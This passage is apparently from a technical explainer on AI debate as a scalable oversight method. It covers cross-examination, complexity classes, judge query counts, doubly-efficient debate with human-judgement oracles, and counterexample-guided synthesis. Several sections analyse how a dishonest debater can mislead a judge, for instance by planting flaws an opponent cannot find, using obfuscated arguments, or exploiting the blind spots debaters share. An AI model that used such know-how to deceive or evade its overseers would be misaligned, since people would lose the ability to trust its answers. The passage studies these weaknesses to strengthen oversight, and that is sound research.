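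Short contradictory statements are usually easy to expose without cross-examination. Cross-examination matters more when Alice's answer is too long to write down. Suppose the town has three siren signals and wants to assign one to each of the 2^40 floods. Some pairs of floods call for conflicting actions, such as heading for the north bank or the south bank, so they must have different signals. Is there a list of signals that gives every conflicting pair different ones? This is another ∃∀ question, but its x is a list with about a trillion entries.

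If four floods all conflict with one another, three signals can't cover them, so the answer is "no". Suppose Alice claims to have a suitable list anyway. Bob names two of the floods and asks for their signals, and she answers "one long blast" and "two short blasts". She can make up two different signals after hearing any pair he names, so Bob never catches her.

If Bob can question copies of Alice from the start of the debate, he can ask two copies about different floods, without either copy knowing the other's question. Alice must therefore have a fixed signal for each flood. This in effect commits her to the whole list, though nobody will read more than two entries. With four floods and three signals, two floods must share a signal. Bob asks about those two, the copies give the same signal, and the judge sees that the list fails.

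These questions make up NEXP, the class in which a "yes" has a witness that may be exponentially long and can be checked in exponential time. An ordinary debate can't be relied on to decide them, because Alice is bound only by what fits in the transcript. A debate with cross-examination can decide all of them, as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* also reports. NEXP is provably larger than NP. By contrast, nobody has ruled out that PSPACE equals P. If it does, an ordinary debate would in principle add nothing to what a quick judge can do alone.

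For this argument to work, Bob has to know what every copy of Alice would answer to every question. Barnes and colleagues get this by assuming that each debater knows everything the other knows. People are also harder to copy than software, so for human debaters they suggested, among other things, teams of two, where one partner leaves the room and later answers a question from the notes taken up to that point.

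Barnes and colleagues were also concerned about training. A dishonest debater under cross-examination needs to be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies, and the opponent may be a copy too. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are identical, teammates lose unless they play the same move, and nobody can coordinate in secret. The other team can foresee any move that a player's teammate can foresee. They think this game has no equilibrium. If they are right, the definition of success that requires every equilibrium to produce correct answers gives no assurance here, because there may be no equilibrium for training to reach.

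### Comparing proposals by complexity class

Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (July 2020) updated a comparison of several proposals for supervising AI systems. A proposal "accesses" a class of questions if a person limited to polynomial time has a strategy that makes every optimally trained model answer all questions in the class correctly. Some of the proposals are versions of amplification, which breaks a question into smaller ones. Others include market making, in which one model predicts what a person will conclude and a second looks for arguments that would change the prediction, and recursive reward modelling, which trains models to help people evaluate other models.

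Table 5: classes that the proposals can access

| Class | Questions it contains | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| P | answerable in polynomial time | imitating a person |
| PSPACE | answerable with polynomial memory | debate |
| EXP | answerable in exponential time | amplification with short messages, market making, recursive reward modelling |
| NEXP | "yes" has a witness checkable in exponential time | debate with cross-examination |
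| R | answerable by some program that always stops | amplification or market making with pointers to texts of any length |

Hubinger first placed amplification and recursive reward modelling at PSPACE, then moved them up after finding a better proof. The proof uses questions such as "what symbol was in cell j of the machine's memory at step i?" The question is short even when i is very large, because a number as large as 2^40 takes only about forty digits in binary. Its answer follows from a few answers about step i − 1. If all of a model's answers are consistent with its answers about the previous step, and it is right about the first step, then it is right about every later step.

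Table 5 ranks amplification above ordinary debate partly because their proofs treat the models differently, so the ranking doesn't show that amplification is the stronger idea. The proof for amplification lets the person put separate questions to a model that answers each one without regard to the others, so the model is bound by all its answers at once, like Alice's copies in the siren case. Debaters in an ordinary debate aren't bound like that. Once cross-examination binds them, debate moves above the short-message form of amplification. The positions also reflect what people have proved so far, and a better proof could move a proposal up.

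Commenters on the original comparison objected to the assumption of optimal models. One argued that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, at least in practice and for large instances. The proposals would solve such problems at their optimum, so by this argument no real model will reach it. The safety arguments for the proposals are about optimal models, so they wouldn't establish that any real model is safe. Hubinger agreed that such arguments may not carry over to real models, but took this as a reason to look for guarantees that hold away from the optimum, and did not count it against the proposals.

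Another commenter pointed out that complexity classes are a poor description of people. A person can solve a satisfiability puzzle with ten clauses, even though the general problem is NP-complete, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though that problem is in P. The classes describe how the resources needed grow with the size of the question, whereas a person has a fixed amount of time and patience. He still found the results worth having, just as a proof that a learning algorithm converges under ideal conditions might give one more confidence in it. He thought the original proof for debate the most convincing because it works by narrowing down a disagreement, which is also the reason for expecting debate to reward honesty in practice. The other proofs simulate an abstract computer step by step, and nobody expects the trained systems to work like that.

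The complexity classes describe what the supervision could reward, but trained models may be able to compute much less. For example, the counting debate would reward a model for giving the exact number of primes below 2^1000, and the judge could settle any dispute about that number in a thousand rounds. The best known algorithm would need about 2^500 steps to find it, though, so a model might have no way to earn the reward.

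## Reducing the judge's check to a single step

Even one plan and one flood can be too much for a person to check. Suppose the town's plan is 200 pages long and gives a route for each of 10,000 households, and Bob's flood is an hour-by-hour account of which roads are underwater. A computer might run H on this pair in a second, but a person who spent five minutes on each household would need about 830 hours.

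The remedy is to make the evaluation of H part of the debate. Once Alice has named a plan x and Bob a flood y, Alice writes out the whole evaluation of H(x, y), line by line, ending in "pass". On each line she gives a result and lists any earlier lines or entries in the plan and the flood that it rests on. Bob then names one line that he says does not follow. The judge reads only that line and what it rests on. If the line follows, Alice wins. Otherwise, Bob wins.

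### Why one line is enough

Table 6 shows a small case with four districts and a flood that cuts off the east. The plan fails, so Alice has to put a false "yes" on line 7. The last three columns show three places where she could introduce the error.

Table 6: three ways to write out a false "pass"

| Line | True entry | Error on line 3 | Error on line 6 | Error on line 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The north's route stays dry | yes | yes | yes | yes |
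| 2. The south's route stays dry | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3. The east's route stays dry | no | **yes** | no | no |
| 4. The west's route stays dry | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5. Lines 1 and 2 are both "yes" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 6. Lines 3 and 4 are both "yes" | no | yes | **yes** | no |
| 7. Lines 5 and 6 are both "yes", so the plan passes | no | yes | yes | **yes** |

If Alice lies on line 3, lines 6 and 7 are also false, but they follow correctly from the lines above them. Bob would lose if he named line 6, because the judge would look at lines 3 and 4, find "yes" on both, and uphold it. He has to name line 3, and the judge then compares the east's route with the flood. Bob can always find the right line by reading from the top and stopping at the first false entry. Everything that entry rests on is true, so the entry can't follow from it. If the plan does pass, Alice can make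 every entry true, and the judge will uphold any line Bob names.

For any pair x and y, H(x, y) is therefore true exactly when some written evaluation survives every challenge to one of its lines. Write w for the evaluation, i for the number of the line Bob names, and C for the judge's check that w ends in "pass" and that line i follows. The town's question becomes

∃x ∀y ∃w ∀i C(x, y, w, i)

This question has four quantifiers but is still in Σ₂P. The two new quantifiers only replace H, which was already quick to evaluate, so neither debater has to search for the new moves. Alice gets w by running H and recording each step, and Bob gets i by running H himself and comparing his steps with hers. The judge now checks a few lines instead of 200 pages.

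### Counting the bits a judge must read

*Debate is efficient with your time* measures how much the judge has to read. Two debaters who can see an n-bit input take turns writing about a yes-or-no question on that input, described by a function f. The judge then reads single bits of the input or the transcript, and may choose each one based on those already read. The debate query complexity of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits the judge must read to reach the right answer whenever the debater defending it plays as well as possible. Bits read from the input and the transcript both count, but the transcript can be any length.

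The main upper bound comes from the written-out evaluation. Suppose a circuit computes f, where a circuit is a network of gates that each combine two bits by "and" or "or". Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs, or points to the final gate if Alice's own value there is against her. (In the paper Alice defends "no", but the argument is the same with the roles swapped.) If the circuit has s gates, the judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which gate Bob means, one bit for the value Alice gave it, and two for its inputs. Therefore

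DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3

For a check with 2^20 gates, about a million, the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits. A check twice as large needs one more bit.

The paper calls this device cross-examination. In the work of Barnes and colleagues, debaters questioned an earlier copy of their opponent, but nobody does so here.

For shallow circuits, the debaters don't need the written evaluation. They start at the final gate and walk back towards the circuit's input. At an "or" gate, Alice picks one of the gate's inputs that she says is "yes", and at an "and" gate, Bob picks one that he says is "no". The walk ends at a single bit of the circuit's input. The judge reads the path and that bit, a total of one more bit than the circuit has layers. But a circuit with n² gates can be n layers deep. For n = 1,000, the judge would then read 1,001 bits, compared with 23 if the debaters write out the evaluation.

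Counting the places the judge might look gives a lower bound on ℓ, the number of bits the judge reads. There is one place to look first, two possible places to look next depending on the first bit, then four, and so on. Over all possible debates, the judge can therefore look in at most 2^ℓ − 1 places. If f depends on all n input bits, these places must include every input bit, since a bit that the judge never reads in any debate can't affect the verdict. So ℓ must be greater than log₂ n. If f depends on all of its 2^20 input bits, for example, the judge must read at least 21 bits.

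Letting the judge choose at random where to look hardly helps. The paper proves that a judge who may be wrong a third of the time must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits. This is compatible with a result that Drucker attributes to Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor (1995), who showed that a judge using a little randomness can decide PSPACE debates by reading a fixed number of bits of the transcript. Debate query complexity also counts the bits the judge reads from the question, which their result does not count.

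Nobody can currently prove that any function in NP needs much more than log₂ n bits. Proving that one needs log₂ n + 6 bits would imply, by the upper bound, that its circuits have at least 8n gates. The best known lower bound for such functions is about 5n, and raising it is a long-standing problem.

### Which questions need only a logarithmic number of bits

The paper's main theorem is that a judge who reads O(log n) bits (at most a constant times log n) can decide exactly the questions in PSPACE/poly. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with an added "advice" string, which can depend only on the question's length and can be no longer than a fixed power of that length.

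In one direction, the proof applies the same device to the judge. After the ordinary debate about a PSPACE question, Alice writes out the judge's computation gate by gate, and Bob names a gate. The computation has at most n^a gates for some fixed a, so a new judge needs to read only a·log₂ n + 3 bits to check the gate Bob named. In the other direction, there are fewer than n^a places where a judge who reads a·log₂ n bits might look. The debaters can leave out any round that the judge would never read, and the advice is a table of polynomial length that lists what the judge does in every case.

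For a million-bit input, the theorem's upper bound on the number of queries depends on the size of the original judge's computation. If that computation has n³ gates, the judge needs to query at most 63 bits. That is still very few, but the constant hidden in O(log n) depends on the problem. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of around 20 queries however complex the problem, but 20 is roughly the lower bound rather than what the theorem guarantees.

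Repeating the trick doesn't lower the bound further. Alice could write out the new judge's computation too, but a judge who may look in any of s places needs a circuit of about size s, so the bound would stay the same or get slightly worse.

### When some of the steps are questions for people

Deciding whether the family at number 12 could manage the path up to the school takes human judgement, which no circuit can supply. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* therefore replaces H with a set of instructions M that can query the human-judgement oracle O with a yes-or-no question at any step. For the town, M might take a million steps and, at 10,000 of them, query a person about whether a route suits a household. The paper's own example is a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and an expert must read every passage. That is far too expensive for producing one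 training example.

The model assumes that both debaters can predict what people would say, so they can consult O freely, but it doesn't assume that they report those predictions honestly. Only the judge's calls to O count as human work, because only those calls involve asking a person.

A debate protocol prescribes an honest strategy for Alice when the true answer is "yes" and for Bob when it is "no". It has completeness c if an honest Alice wins with probability at least c against every possible Bob, and soundness s if no Alice beats an honest Bob with probability above s, where c is above one half and s below it. The protocol is doubly efficient if three conditions hold:

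- The honest strategies run in polynomial time.
- The judge's time grows no faster than in proportion to the length of the question and of one query to O.
- The number of human judgements grows more slowly than the question, and ideally not at all.

A doubly-efficient protocol allows the dishonest debater unlimited computing power. The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie therefore becomes a theorem, but only for lies about how M runs. M only evaluates a flood that somebody has already named, and efficient debaters may be unable to find the right one.

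Theorem 5.1 covers the case where O always gives the same verdict on the same question. Suppose M takes T steps and uses S bits of memory. The debaters repeatedly halve the part of M's run in dispute, as in the proof for PSPACE. Each honest debater does little more work than running M once. The judge reads Alice's snapshots of M's memory at the roughly log₂ T midpoints and asks one person at most one question.

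The snapshots take up the most space, since twenty of them come to 4,000 pages if the memory has to hold the 200-page plan. Theorem 5.3 avoids them by using the written-out evaluation. Alice writes out the entire run of M, Bob names a step, and the judge reads only the entries that step depends on. The check again needs at most one human judgement, however many questions for people M contains.

The single-step check reduces the human judge's work during training, when people judge the debates. When people later use the system, Alice and Bob still follow the protocol, but no human takes part, and the user relies on Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

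### When people disagree

Ask several residents whether the family at number 12 could manage the path, and perhaps three in four will say yes. The paper models this by letting O answer at random, as if each question went to a person drawn from the population. Alice can no longer write down the correct verdict, because there isn't one. The debate then runs as follows:

1. At each step of M, Alice states the probability p that the answer is "yes", given the entries so far.
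2. Alice and Bob each contribute a random number between 0 and 1. Copies of the debaters supply the numbers, and no copy sees the other side's number.
3. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is at most p, the entry is "yes". The result is evenly spread between 0 and 1 as long as either number is, so neither side can steer it.
4. Bob may stop the debate at any step where he thinks p is wrong. The judge then puts that step to a large sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to p. If Bob never stops the debate, Alice wins if the last entry is "yes".

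The paper illustrates this with a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out one study and estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would find a clear flaw in it. Bob objects, so the judge sends the study to human raters. Alice wins if about three-quarters of them find a clear flaw.

This protocol requires M to be stable. M must be K-Lipschitz, meaning that a change of at most δ in the probability of each verdict changes M's chance of answering "yes" by less than K times δ. K is small if M averages many people's answers, but very large if M checks whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, because a single changed answer then reverses the result. If M is K-Lipschitz, Theorem 6.2 gives completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. The number of human judgements is proportional to K² and does not depend on T.

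The judge's sample is large, even though its size is independent of T. It has 192d² ln 100 answers, where d is 150K rounded up, so for K = 1 the judge needs about 20 million answers to one question. The sample has to be this large because Alice's p must match it to within 1/600, and an ordinary poll of 1,000 people can easily be out by three percentage points. Asking people all 10,000 of the town's questions once would take far fewer answers. An honest debater may also win only three debates in five, and bringing the risk of a wrong answer below 1% would then take the majority verdict of about 130 independent debates. These constants come from one proof, and better ones may be possible.

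The town's check is also about as unstable as a check can be, because the plan fails if even one household can't get out. Suppose everybody would approve every route. If the chance of approval fell from 1 to 0.9999 for each of the 10,000 households, the chance that all the answers are "yes" would fall from 1 to 0.37, so K is above 6,000. The theorem only saves human work when K is well below the square root of T, which is 1,000 for a million steps. M could reduce K to about 32 by asking five people about each household and going by the majority, but the sample would still need some 20 billion answers.

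A computer has checked part of the proof. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* uses Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a program can verify, to prove that the honest side wins with the stated probabilities. It also counts each player's calls to O, but it doesn't cover memory or any other running time. Its random numbers come from outside the debate, whereas in the published protocol the debaters produce them jointly.

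### Spot checks without an opponent

The judge may not need Bob if the result is stable enough. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate relies on two equally able systems that are properly motivated to oppose each other, one of which tells the truth. They design single-prover protocols for computations that are ε-robust, meaning that the output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers change.

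The prover claims to have a complete list of M's questions to people, with the answers, and proves by ordinary interactive methods that these answers lead to "yes". If the true result is "no", any such list must be wrong in more than a fraction ε of its entries. The judge picks entries at random and asks real people those questions. After checking somewhat more than 1/ε entries, the judge has very probably found a wrong one. Where later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover must also send a checksum of the list at the start, so that it can't change the list to suit the judge's choices.

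Suppose a plan needs approval from 80% of households and has it from 95%. It would still pass if 1% of the answers changed, so the judge could check it with a few hundred questions, or at most a few thousand, instead of 10,000. A plan that must work for every household has no such margin. Asking five people about each household doesn't create a margin, because changing three of the five answers about one household can still reverse the result. With 50,000 answers in total, ε would be about 2 in 50,000, and the judge would need at least 25,000 spot checks, more than the 10,000 judgements they were meant to replace. The claim that no objection succeeds also tends to require every case to pass.

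### A plan that comes with its own argument

The remaining theorems in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* let Alice supply a witness. She first writes down w, which contains a plan and a step-by-step argument that the plan works. M now goes through the argument and checks whether each step clearly follows. Alice writes out the run of M, Bob names a line, and the judge checks that line.

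In this protocol Bob objects to a step in Alice's argument, so he never has to name a flood. Suppose Alice argues that the town has ruled out floods above the 20-metre contour and that every road in plan C runs higher than that. This short argument covers every flood at once. If one of the roads dips to 18 metres, Bob finds the error by going through the argument, which takes him about as long as running M, instead of searching 2^40 floods for one that closes that road. When no safe plan exists, every argument Alice could give contains a step that M would reject, so Bob can always point to one.

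The work has moved to Alice, but the theorem gives an honest Alice her witness and doesn't count the time she would need to find the plan or the argument. It also applies only where a person with enough patience could check the whole argument. A safe plan might survive each flood for a different reason, and the argument could then be too long for anyone to write out.

Table 7: human judgements in doubly-efficient debate

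| Protocol | Main assumption | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the dispute | fixed verdicts, S bits of memory | O(S log T) | at most 1 |
| Written-out run, one named step | fixed verdicts | O(l log T) | at most 1 |
| Written-out run, random verdicts | M is K-Lipschitz | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²), about 20 million for K = 1 |
| Witness, fixed verdicts | Alice has a checkable argument | O(l log T) | at most 1 |
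| Witness, random verdicts | Alice has a checkable argument and M is K-Lipschitz | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

Here l is the length of one question to O.

### How much one step can contain

In the circuit example, 20 of the 23 bits only tell the judge where to look, and the judge then checks one "and" or "or". When the step is a question for a person, it takes as long as that person needs to answer, perhaps a minute for one household's route and a day for a clause in a contract. The oracle model counts either as a single judgement. *Debate is efficient with your time* lists the effect of such human queries among its open problems.

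That paper also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Writing out H and finding a wrong gate don't require such power, but finding the plan, finding the flood, and choosing the moves in a long PSPACE debate may. The paper leaves open whether the logarithmic bound still holds when the debaters' computing power is limited, or when the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters can't inspect.

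The doubly-efficient protocols limit the honest debaters' computing time but require them to predict human judgement very accurately. When verdicts are fixed, an honest Alice must predict all 10,000 correctly, because Bob can win by naming any one she got wrong, even if it makes no difference to the result. If she is right 99.9% of the time and her errors are independent, she gets the whole list right about once in 22,000 attempts. The paper leaves open whether debaters could succeed with only an approximate knowledge of human judgement.

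A step must also make sense to a judge who has read nothing else. Suppose that, according to line 4,112, a household can be ready to leave in fifteen minutes, but according to line 77, one of its members is on a ventilator. If M doesn't list line 77 as something line 4,112 depends on, the judge never sees it and will probably uphold the claim. Adding context to each question avoids such mistakes but makes every question longer, and in the worst case the judge has to read the whole plan.

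Bob can't repair an omission in M, because he may only object that Alice failed to carry out M correctly. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how Robert Moses, who held no elected office, drafted New York laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, and how the legislators who voted for the laws did not notice. A judge shown one of those phrases alone might well have approved it. To detect the problem, M would need a step that checks what the phrases do together, and M's author would have had to think of including that step.

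## How the objector finds a counterexample

When Bob names a flood, the judge can use the written-out evaluation to find out with one small check whether that flood defeats the plan. But Bob has to find the flood first, and the plan may fail in only one of 2^40 floods. The proof that best play gives the right answer assumes that Bob always finds it.

### How hard Bob's search can be

If Bob could do this quickly for every plan, anybody could check a plan by asking him for a flood and applying H to the pair. If the plan passed, it would survive every flood, because Bob would have named a fatal one if there were any. The question ∀y H(x, y) would then be in P. Some questions of this form are as hard as any in coNP, so P would equal NP.

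The host's puzzle about his acquaintances shows that finding an objection can require a hard search. Suppose the manufacturer wants a program that prints "ok" on every input. Alice offers one that prints "ok" unless the input is a list of twelve of the host's acquaintances with no feud among them. H can check a counterexample by running the program on it, but Bob can find one only by solving the puzzle. Alice could build a similar program around any other NP question, so if Bob could find every flaw, he could also find every NP witness.

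Many such puzzles are easy, but Alice chooses the program, so she can pick a hard one. She can also plant a flaw that she knows and Bob can't find. For example, she can multiply two 300-digit primes and write a program that fails only when the input is one of them. Multiplying the primes takes a fraction of a second, but recovering them from the product would take far longer than a lifetime with any known method on an ordinary computer.

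Bob can read the program and see that it fails on any factor of the product. He can also run a quick test to confirm that the product isn't prime, so he knows that a failing input exists. But the two-move game requires him to name one, and he loses because he can't find a factor, which makes lying easier than refuting the lie in this case. Under different rules, Bob could win by showing that a failing input must exist, since H can run the primality test. But this works only because there is a quick way to tell that a number has factors without finding them, and nobody knows a comparable test for NP-complete puzzles.

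Irving and colleagues avoid the problem in their analysis by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) notes that Irving and others had raised the general difficulty years earlier, which is that debate might fail because the best play is sometimes computationally intractable.

### What two quick debaters can decide

Doubly-efficient debate requires the honest strategies to run in polynomial time, so honest debaters don't need unlimited computing power. A short derivation from the definitions shows that this requirement restricts which questions a debate can decide.

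Suppose a protocol has a quick honest strategy for Alice, who starts with a witness w, and a quick honest strategy for Bob. Both strategies are fixed programs, so anyone can run one against the other and apply the judge's rule to the result. There are two cases:

- If the true answer is "yes" and w is a good witness, Alice wins, because completeness guarantees that she beats every possible Bob.
- If the true answer is "no", Bob wins whatever w is. Soundness guarantees that he beats every possible Alice, including one who runs the honest program on a worthless w.

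So w is a witness for "yes" that anyone can check quickly, and the question is in NP. If the programs call the human-judgement oracle O, the question is in NP^O, which is NP with calls to O allowed. If the programs or people's verdicts involve chance, a good w wins with probability at least c and a bad one with probability at most s, and we can distinguish them by repeating the runs. The question is then in MA^O, where MA is the version of NP whose check may use random numbers.

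Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) published half of this argument in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, which asks whether a prover can show that a witness exists without revealing it. For example, an employer might want to know that an employee is fit to work at heights without seeing the medical records. They let the judge run honest Bob's program, which turns the debate into a protocol with one prover. They note that this step needs honest Bob to run in polynomial time. They then show that for some computations no one-prover protocol of this kind can keep the witness secret. The derivation above also runs honest Alice's program, once somebody has supplied w.

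The limit restricts which questions a debate can decide, but a debate can still save people a lot of work. When people's verdicts are fixed, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives a protocol for every question in NP^O, so debates with quick honest strategies decide exactly the questions in that class.

Σ₂P-complete questions, such as finding the shortest equivalent formula, can't be settled this way unless Σ₂P equals NP. Randomized protocols don't remove this limit, because one for a Σ₂P-complete question would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its second level.

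If H is a person's opinion, the limit doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. In a run between honest Alice and honest Bob, the resident judges only a tiny share of the 2^40 floods. As with a single prover, changing the verdict on any other flood doesn't change the run, so Alice would still win even if that change made her plan unsafe.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* asks whether honest debaters could have efficient strategies for problems whose solutions have no polynomial-length transcript that people could verify. The derivation rules this out if the debaters draw only on O and the honest side must win in every case, because the record of honest Alice playing honest Bob would be such a transcript. Any extension therefore has to relax one of these conditions.

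*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* relaxes the first by giving the debaters a second oracle for their own heuristics, which can answer questions to which people would reply "I don't know". Each of its answers corresponds to a larger number of steps that people could judge. If that number is polynomial, the questions are still in NP^O. But if a thousand heuristic steps each expand into a million human-sized ones, the resulting billion steps may be too many for the debaters to write out. The debate would then have to expand only a few of the thousand, and Bob would have to know which.

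### An objector who can search

Bob can get past the NP limit if he has a box that answers NP questions. He first asks whether any flood defeats plan C. If one does, he asks whether some fatal flood leaves the first road open. If so, he leaves that road open in his flood, and otherwise he closes it. He then asks the same about the second road, keeping the first as he set it, and continues through the remaining roads. After 41 questions he has a complete fatal flood.

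If Bob plays this way and Alice starts with a safe plan whenever one exists, the two-move game decides every question in Σ₂P. It decides no others, because anyone with the same box could check Alice's plan by running Bob's program, and Σ₂P is exactly the class of questions whose witnesses can be checked with such a box.

Nobody has a box that answers every question quickly, but a SAT solver can often take its place. A SAT solver is a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. In *Understanding and Extending Incremental Determinization for 2QBF*, Rabe, Tentrup and colleagues (2018) rely on many such NP-complete checks and report that solvers handle them quickly in practice. Bob can use a solver when H is a map calculation or a program, because he can write either as a formula. When H is a resident's opinion, he first needs a prediction of that opinion that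 is good enough to search with.

### Finding a plan by collecting objections

In all these arguments Alice started with a safe plan, but in practice she has to find one. Program designers face the same problem, and many use a method called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS).

In *Program sketching*, Solar-Lezama (2012) describes its use in a system called Sketch. A programmer writes a program with holes, and Sketch searches for values to fill them so that the program works on every input. In symbols, it solves ∃φ ∀σ Q(φ, σ), where φ fills the holes and σ is an input. Solar-Lezama also describes this as a game between an "angelic" player, who fills the holes to keep the program from failing, and a "demonic" adversary, who chooses inputs that might make it fail. The angelic player has to choose fixed values that work for every input, just as Alice has to commit to one plan.

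For the town, the method keeps a list of floods and repeats two steps:

1. Look for a plan that passes against every flood on the list. If there isn't one, stop, because no safe plan exists.
2. Look for a flood that defeats this plan. If there isn't one, stop, because the plan is safe. Otherwise, add the flood to the list and go back to step 1.

Step 1 looks for a plan that passes a finite list of checks, and step 2 looks for a flood that defeats one given plan. Both are NP search problems, so a SAT solver can attempt them, although the original question is in Σ₂P.

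Table 8 shows the method applied to the two small towns, starting with an empty list. The first two rounds are the same in both towns.

Table 8: collecting objections

| Round | Objections on the list | Plan proposed | Objection found in Table 1 | Objection found in Table 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | B | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3, 2 | C | none, so C is safe | 4 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 4 | D | | 1 |
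| 5 | 3, 2, 4, 1 | none left | | no safe plan exists |

In Table 1 the search ends without testing plan D. In Table 2 it ends when no plan passes against all four objections. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) explains why the second result means that no plan is safe. A safe plan would have to pass against every flood, including those on the list.

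Alice changes her plan from round to round here, which the rules of a debate forbid. But she can't keep switching between plans A and B as the consultant did, because every new plan has to survive all the earlier objections at once. Once objection 3 is on the list, she can never go back to plan A.

Sometimes a single objection eliminates every wrong answer. Solar-Lezama's simplest example is a program that multiplies its input by an unknown constant and should return the input added to itself. Suppose the list contains only the input 0. Any constant passes, so the method might propose 7. The check then finds that 7 fails on the input 1, where the program should return 2, and only the constant 2 passes on that input.

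He hypothesizes that a few inputs are enough to identify a correct program for most sketches, and calls this the bounded observation hypothesis. For a program that removes an item from a doubly linked list, for example, the cases that matter are removing a middle item, the first item, the last item, and the only item. The evidence is empirical. In a sketch of the AES encryption cipher, the system had to find more than 1,024 constants of 32 bits each, which allows at least 2^32,768 combinations. It found a correct one after examining about 600 candidates.

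The number of rounds matters more if a person has to perform H, since 600 rounds would take 600 judgements at one per round. Alice would also have to predict how the judge would assess each new plan against the old floods, because asking the judge every time would take far more judgements.

### When each objection defeats only one plan

Every round eliminates at least the plan just proposed and adds a new flood to the list, so the method must stop by the time it runs out of plans or floods. With 2^40 of each, that could still take about a trillion rounds.

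Table 2 is a small example of the worst case, because each objection defeats exactly one plan. The same could happen in the full-sized town if every plan failed in a different flood and coped with all the others. Each objection would then rule out only one plan out of a trillion, however good Bob was at finding objections.

One of Solar-Lezama's program sketches adds two 4-bit numbers by looking up the answer in a table whose entries all start blank. Each input gives information about only one entry, so the search needed 256 rounds, one for each possible input. For two 32-bit numbers, the same design would need 2^64 rounds.

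In an even simpler case, Rabe and colleagues ask whether every 32-bit number x has a number y equal to it. In ∃∀ form, the question is whether some 32-bit number differs from every 32-bit number. None does, because every number equals itself. But a counterexample to one candidate doesn't rule out the next, and Rabe and colleagues report that most algorithms go through all 2^32 pairs unless an earlier step simplifies the formula.

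A person would answer the question with the rule "whatever number you name, I reply with the same number." Incremental determinization, the method that Rabe and colleagues develop, tries to find such a rule, giving y as a function of x, without needing to collect individual values. In a debate, Bob could refute every plan at once with a rule that gives, for any plan, a flood that defeats it. In the worst case for the town, the rule might be "flood the roads that the plan leaves unguarded". Neither method is always better in practice. Rabe and colleagues found that competition results varied a lot between benchmarks, and that adding counterexample-guided reasoning to their method improved it significantly.

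How Bob words an objection also affects how many plans it eliminates. *Introduction to Program Synthesis* discusses a program that should add 10 to its input, double the result and then add 1. A wrong candidate doubles the input first and then adds 10 and 1. Here the counterexample records the input and every intermediate value. If the next candidate adds 1 before 10, its output is the same and just as wrong, but its intermediate values differ, so the old counterexample doesn't apply to it. Similarly, if Bob objected that bus 7 will be on the flooded bridge at 14:05, Alice could move the departure by a minute and offer an equally dangerous plan. It would be more useful for Bob to object that the bridge is underwater from 14:00 to 18:00.

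Egolf and Tripakis (2026), in *Recursive Program Synthesis from Sketches and Mixed-Quantifier Properties*, use counterexamples to rule out groups of candidates. Their algorithm turns each failure into constraints on how a program may be written, so it can skip other programs that break the same constraints. They also handle questions with an extra "there exists" at the end, such as whether some plan can be corrected after any flood. For these, the algorithm searches for both the main program and a rule that produces the correction. This would turn the town's ∃∀∃ question into an ∃∀ question, where x is a plan plus a rule for correcting it, but only if a short enough rule exists.

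Choosing smaller counterexamples does not necessarily help the search succeed. In *Are There Good Mistakes?*, Jha and Seshia (2014) compared the standard method with a version that always uses minimal counterexamples, and found that both can find a correct program in exactly the same candidate spaces. A third version, which limits each counterexample by the size of earlier ones, succeeds in some spaces where the standard method fails, and vice versa. These results only concern whether the search can succeed, so minimal counterexamples might still reduce the number of rounds.

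### What it means when a plan survives

Step 2 can declare a plan safe only if Bob would have found any fatal flood that existed. Many versions of the method don't guarantee this. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) notes that the component that looks for counterexamples need not be able to certify that a program is correct. Sketch guarantees a program only for inputs up to a chosen size. In one example, it took less than a minute on a laptop to produce a program that reverses a linked list, but it guaranteed the program only for lists with fewer than four items.

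If Bob sometimes misses a flaw, the search can end with an unsafe plan, but it will never rule out every plan when a safe one exists. H has confirmed each objection on the list, so if Alice has searched all the plans and none passes, there is no safe plan, however weak Bob is.

A surviving plan has to be judged by probability. Let p be the probability that a plan is safe before anybody attacks it, and let m be the probability that an objector misses the flaw in an unsafe plan. If k objectors attack the plan independently and all fail, the probability that it is safe becomes

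p / (p + (1 − p) m^k)

The earlier figure of 91% assumes that p is 0.5, m is 0.1 and only one objector attacks. A second failed attack raises it to 99%, and a third to 99.9%. This calculation assumes that objectors miss flaws independently of one another. If they all have the same blind spot, they miss the same flaws, and the probability stays at 91% however many of them try.

Objectors may share only some blind spots. Suppose they all overlook the same 5% of flaws and miss others independently. If a plan starts with a 50% chance of being sound, that chance can't rise above 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 95%, however many objectors fail to find a flaw. Running the same model several times can reveal flaws it sometimes misses, but not flaws it can never recognise. Since Irving and colleagues suggest giving Alice and Bob the same network weights, Alice might also fail to see those flaws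 in her own plans.

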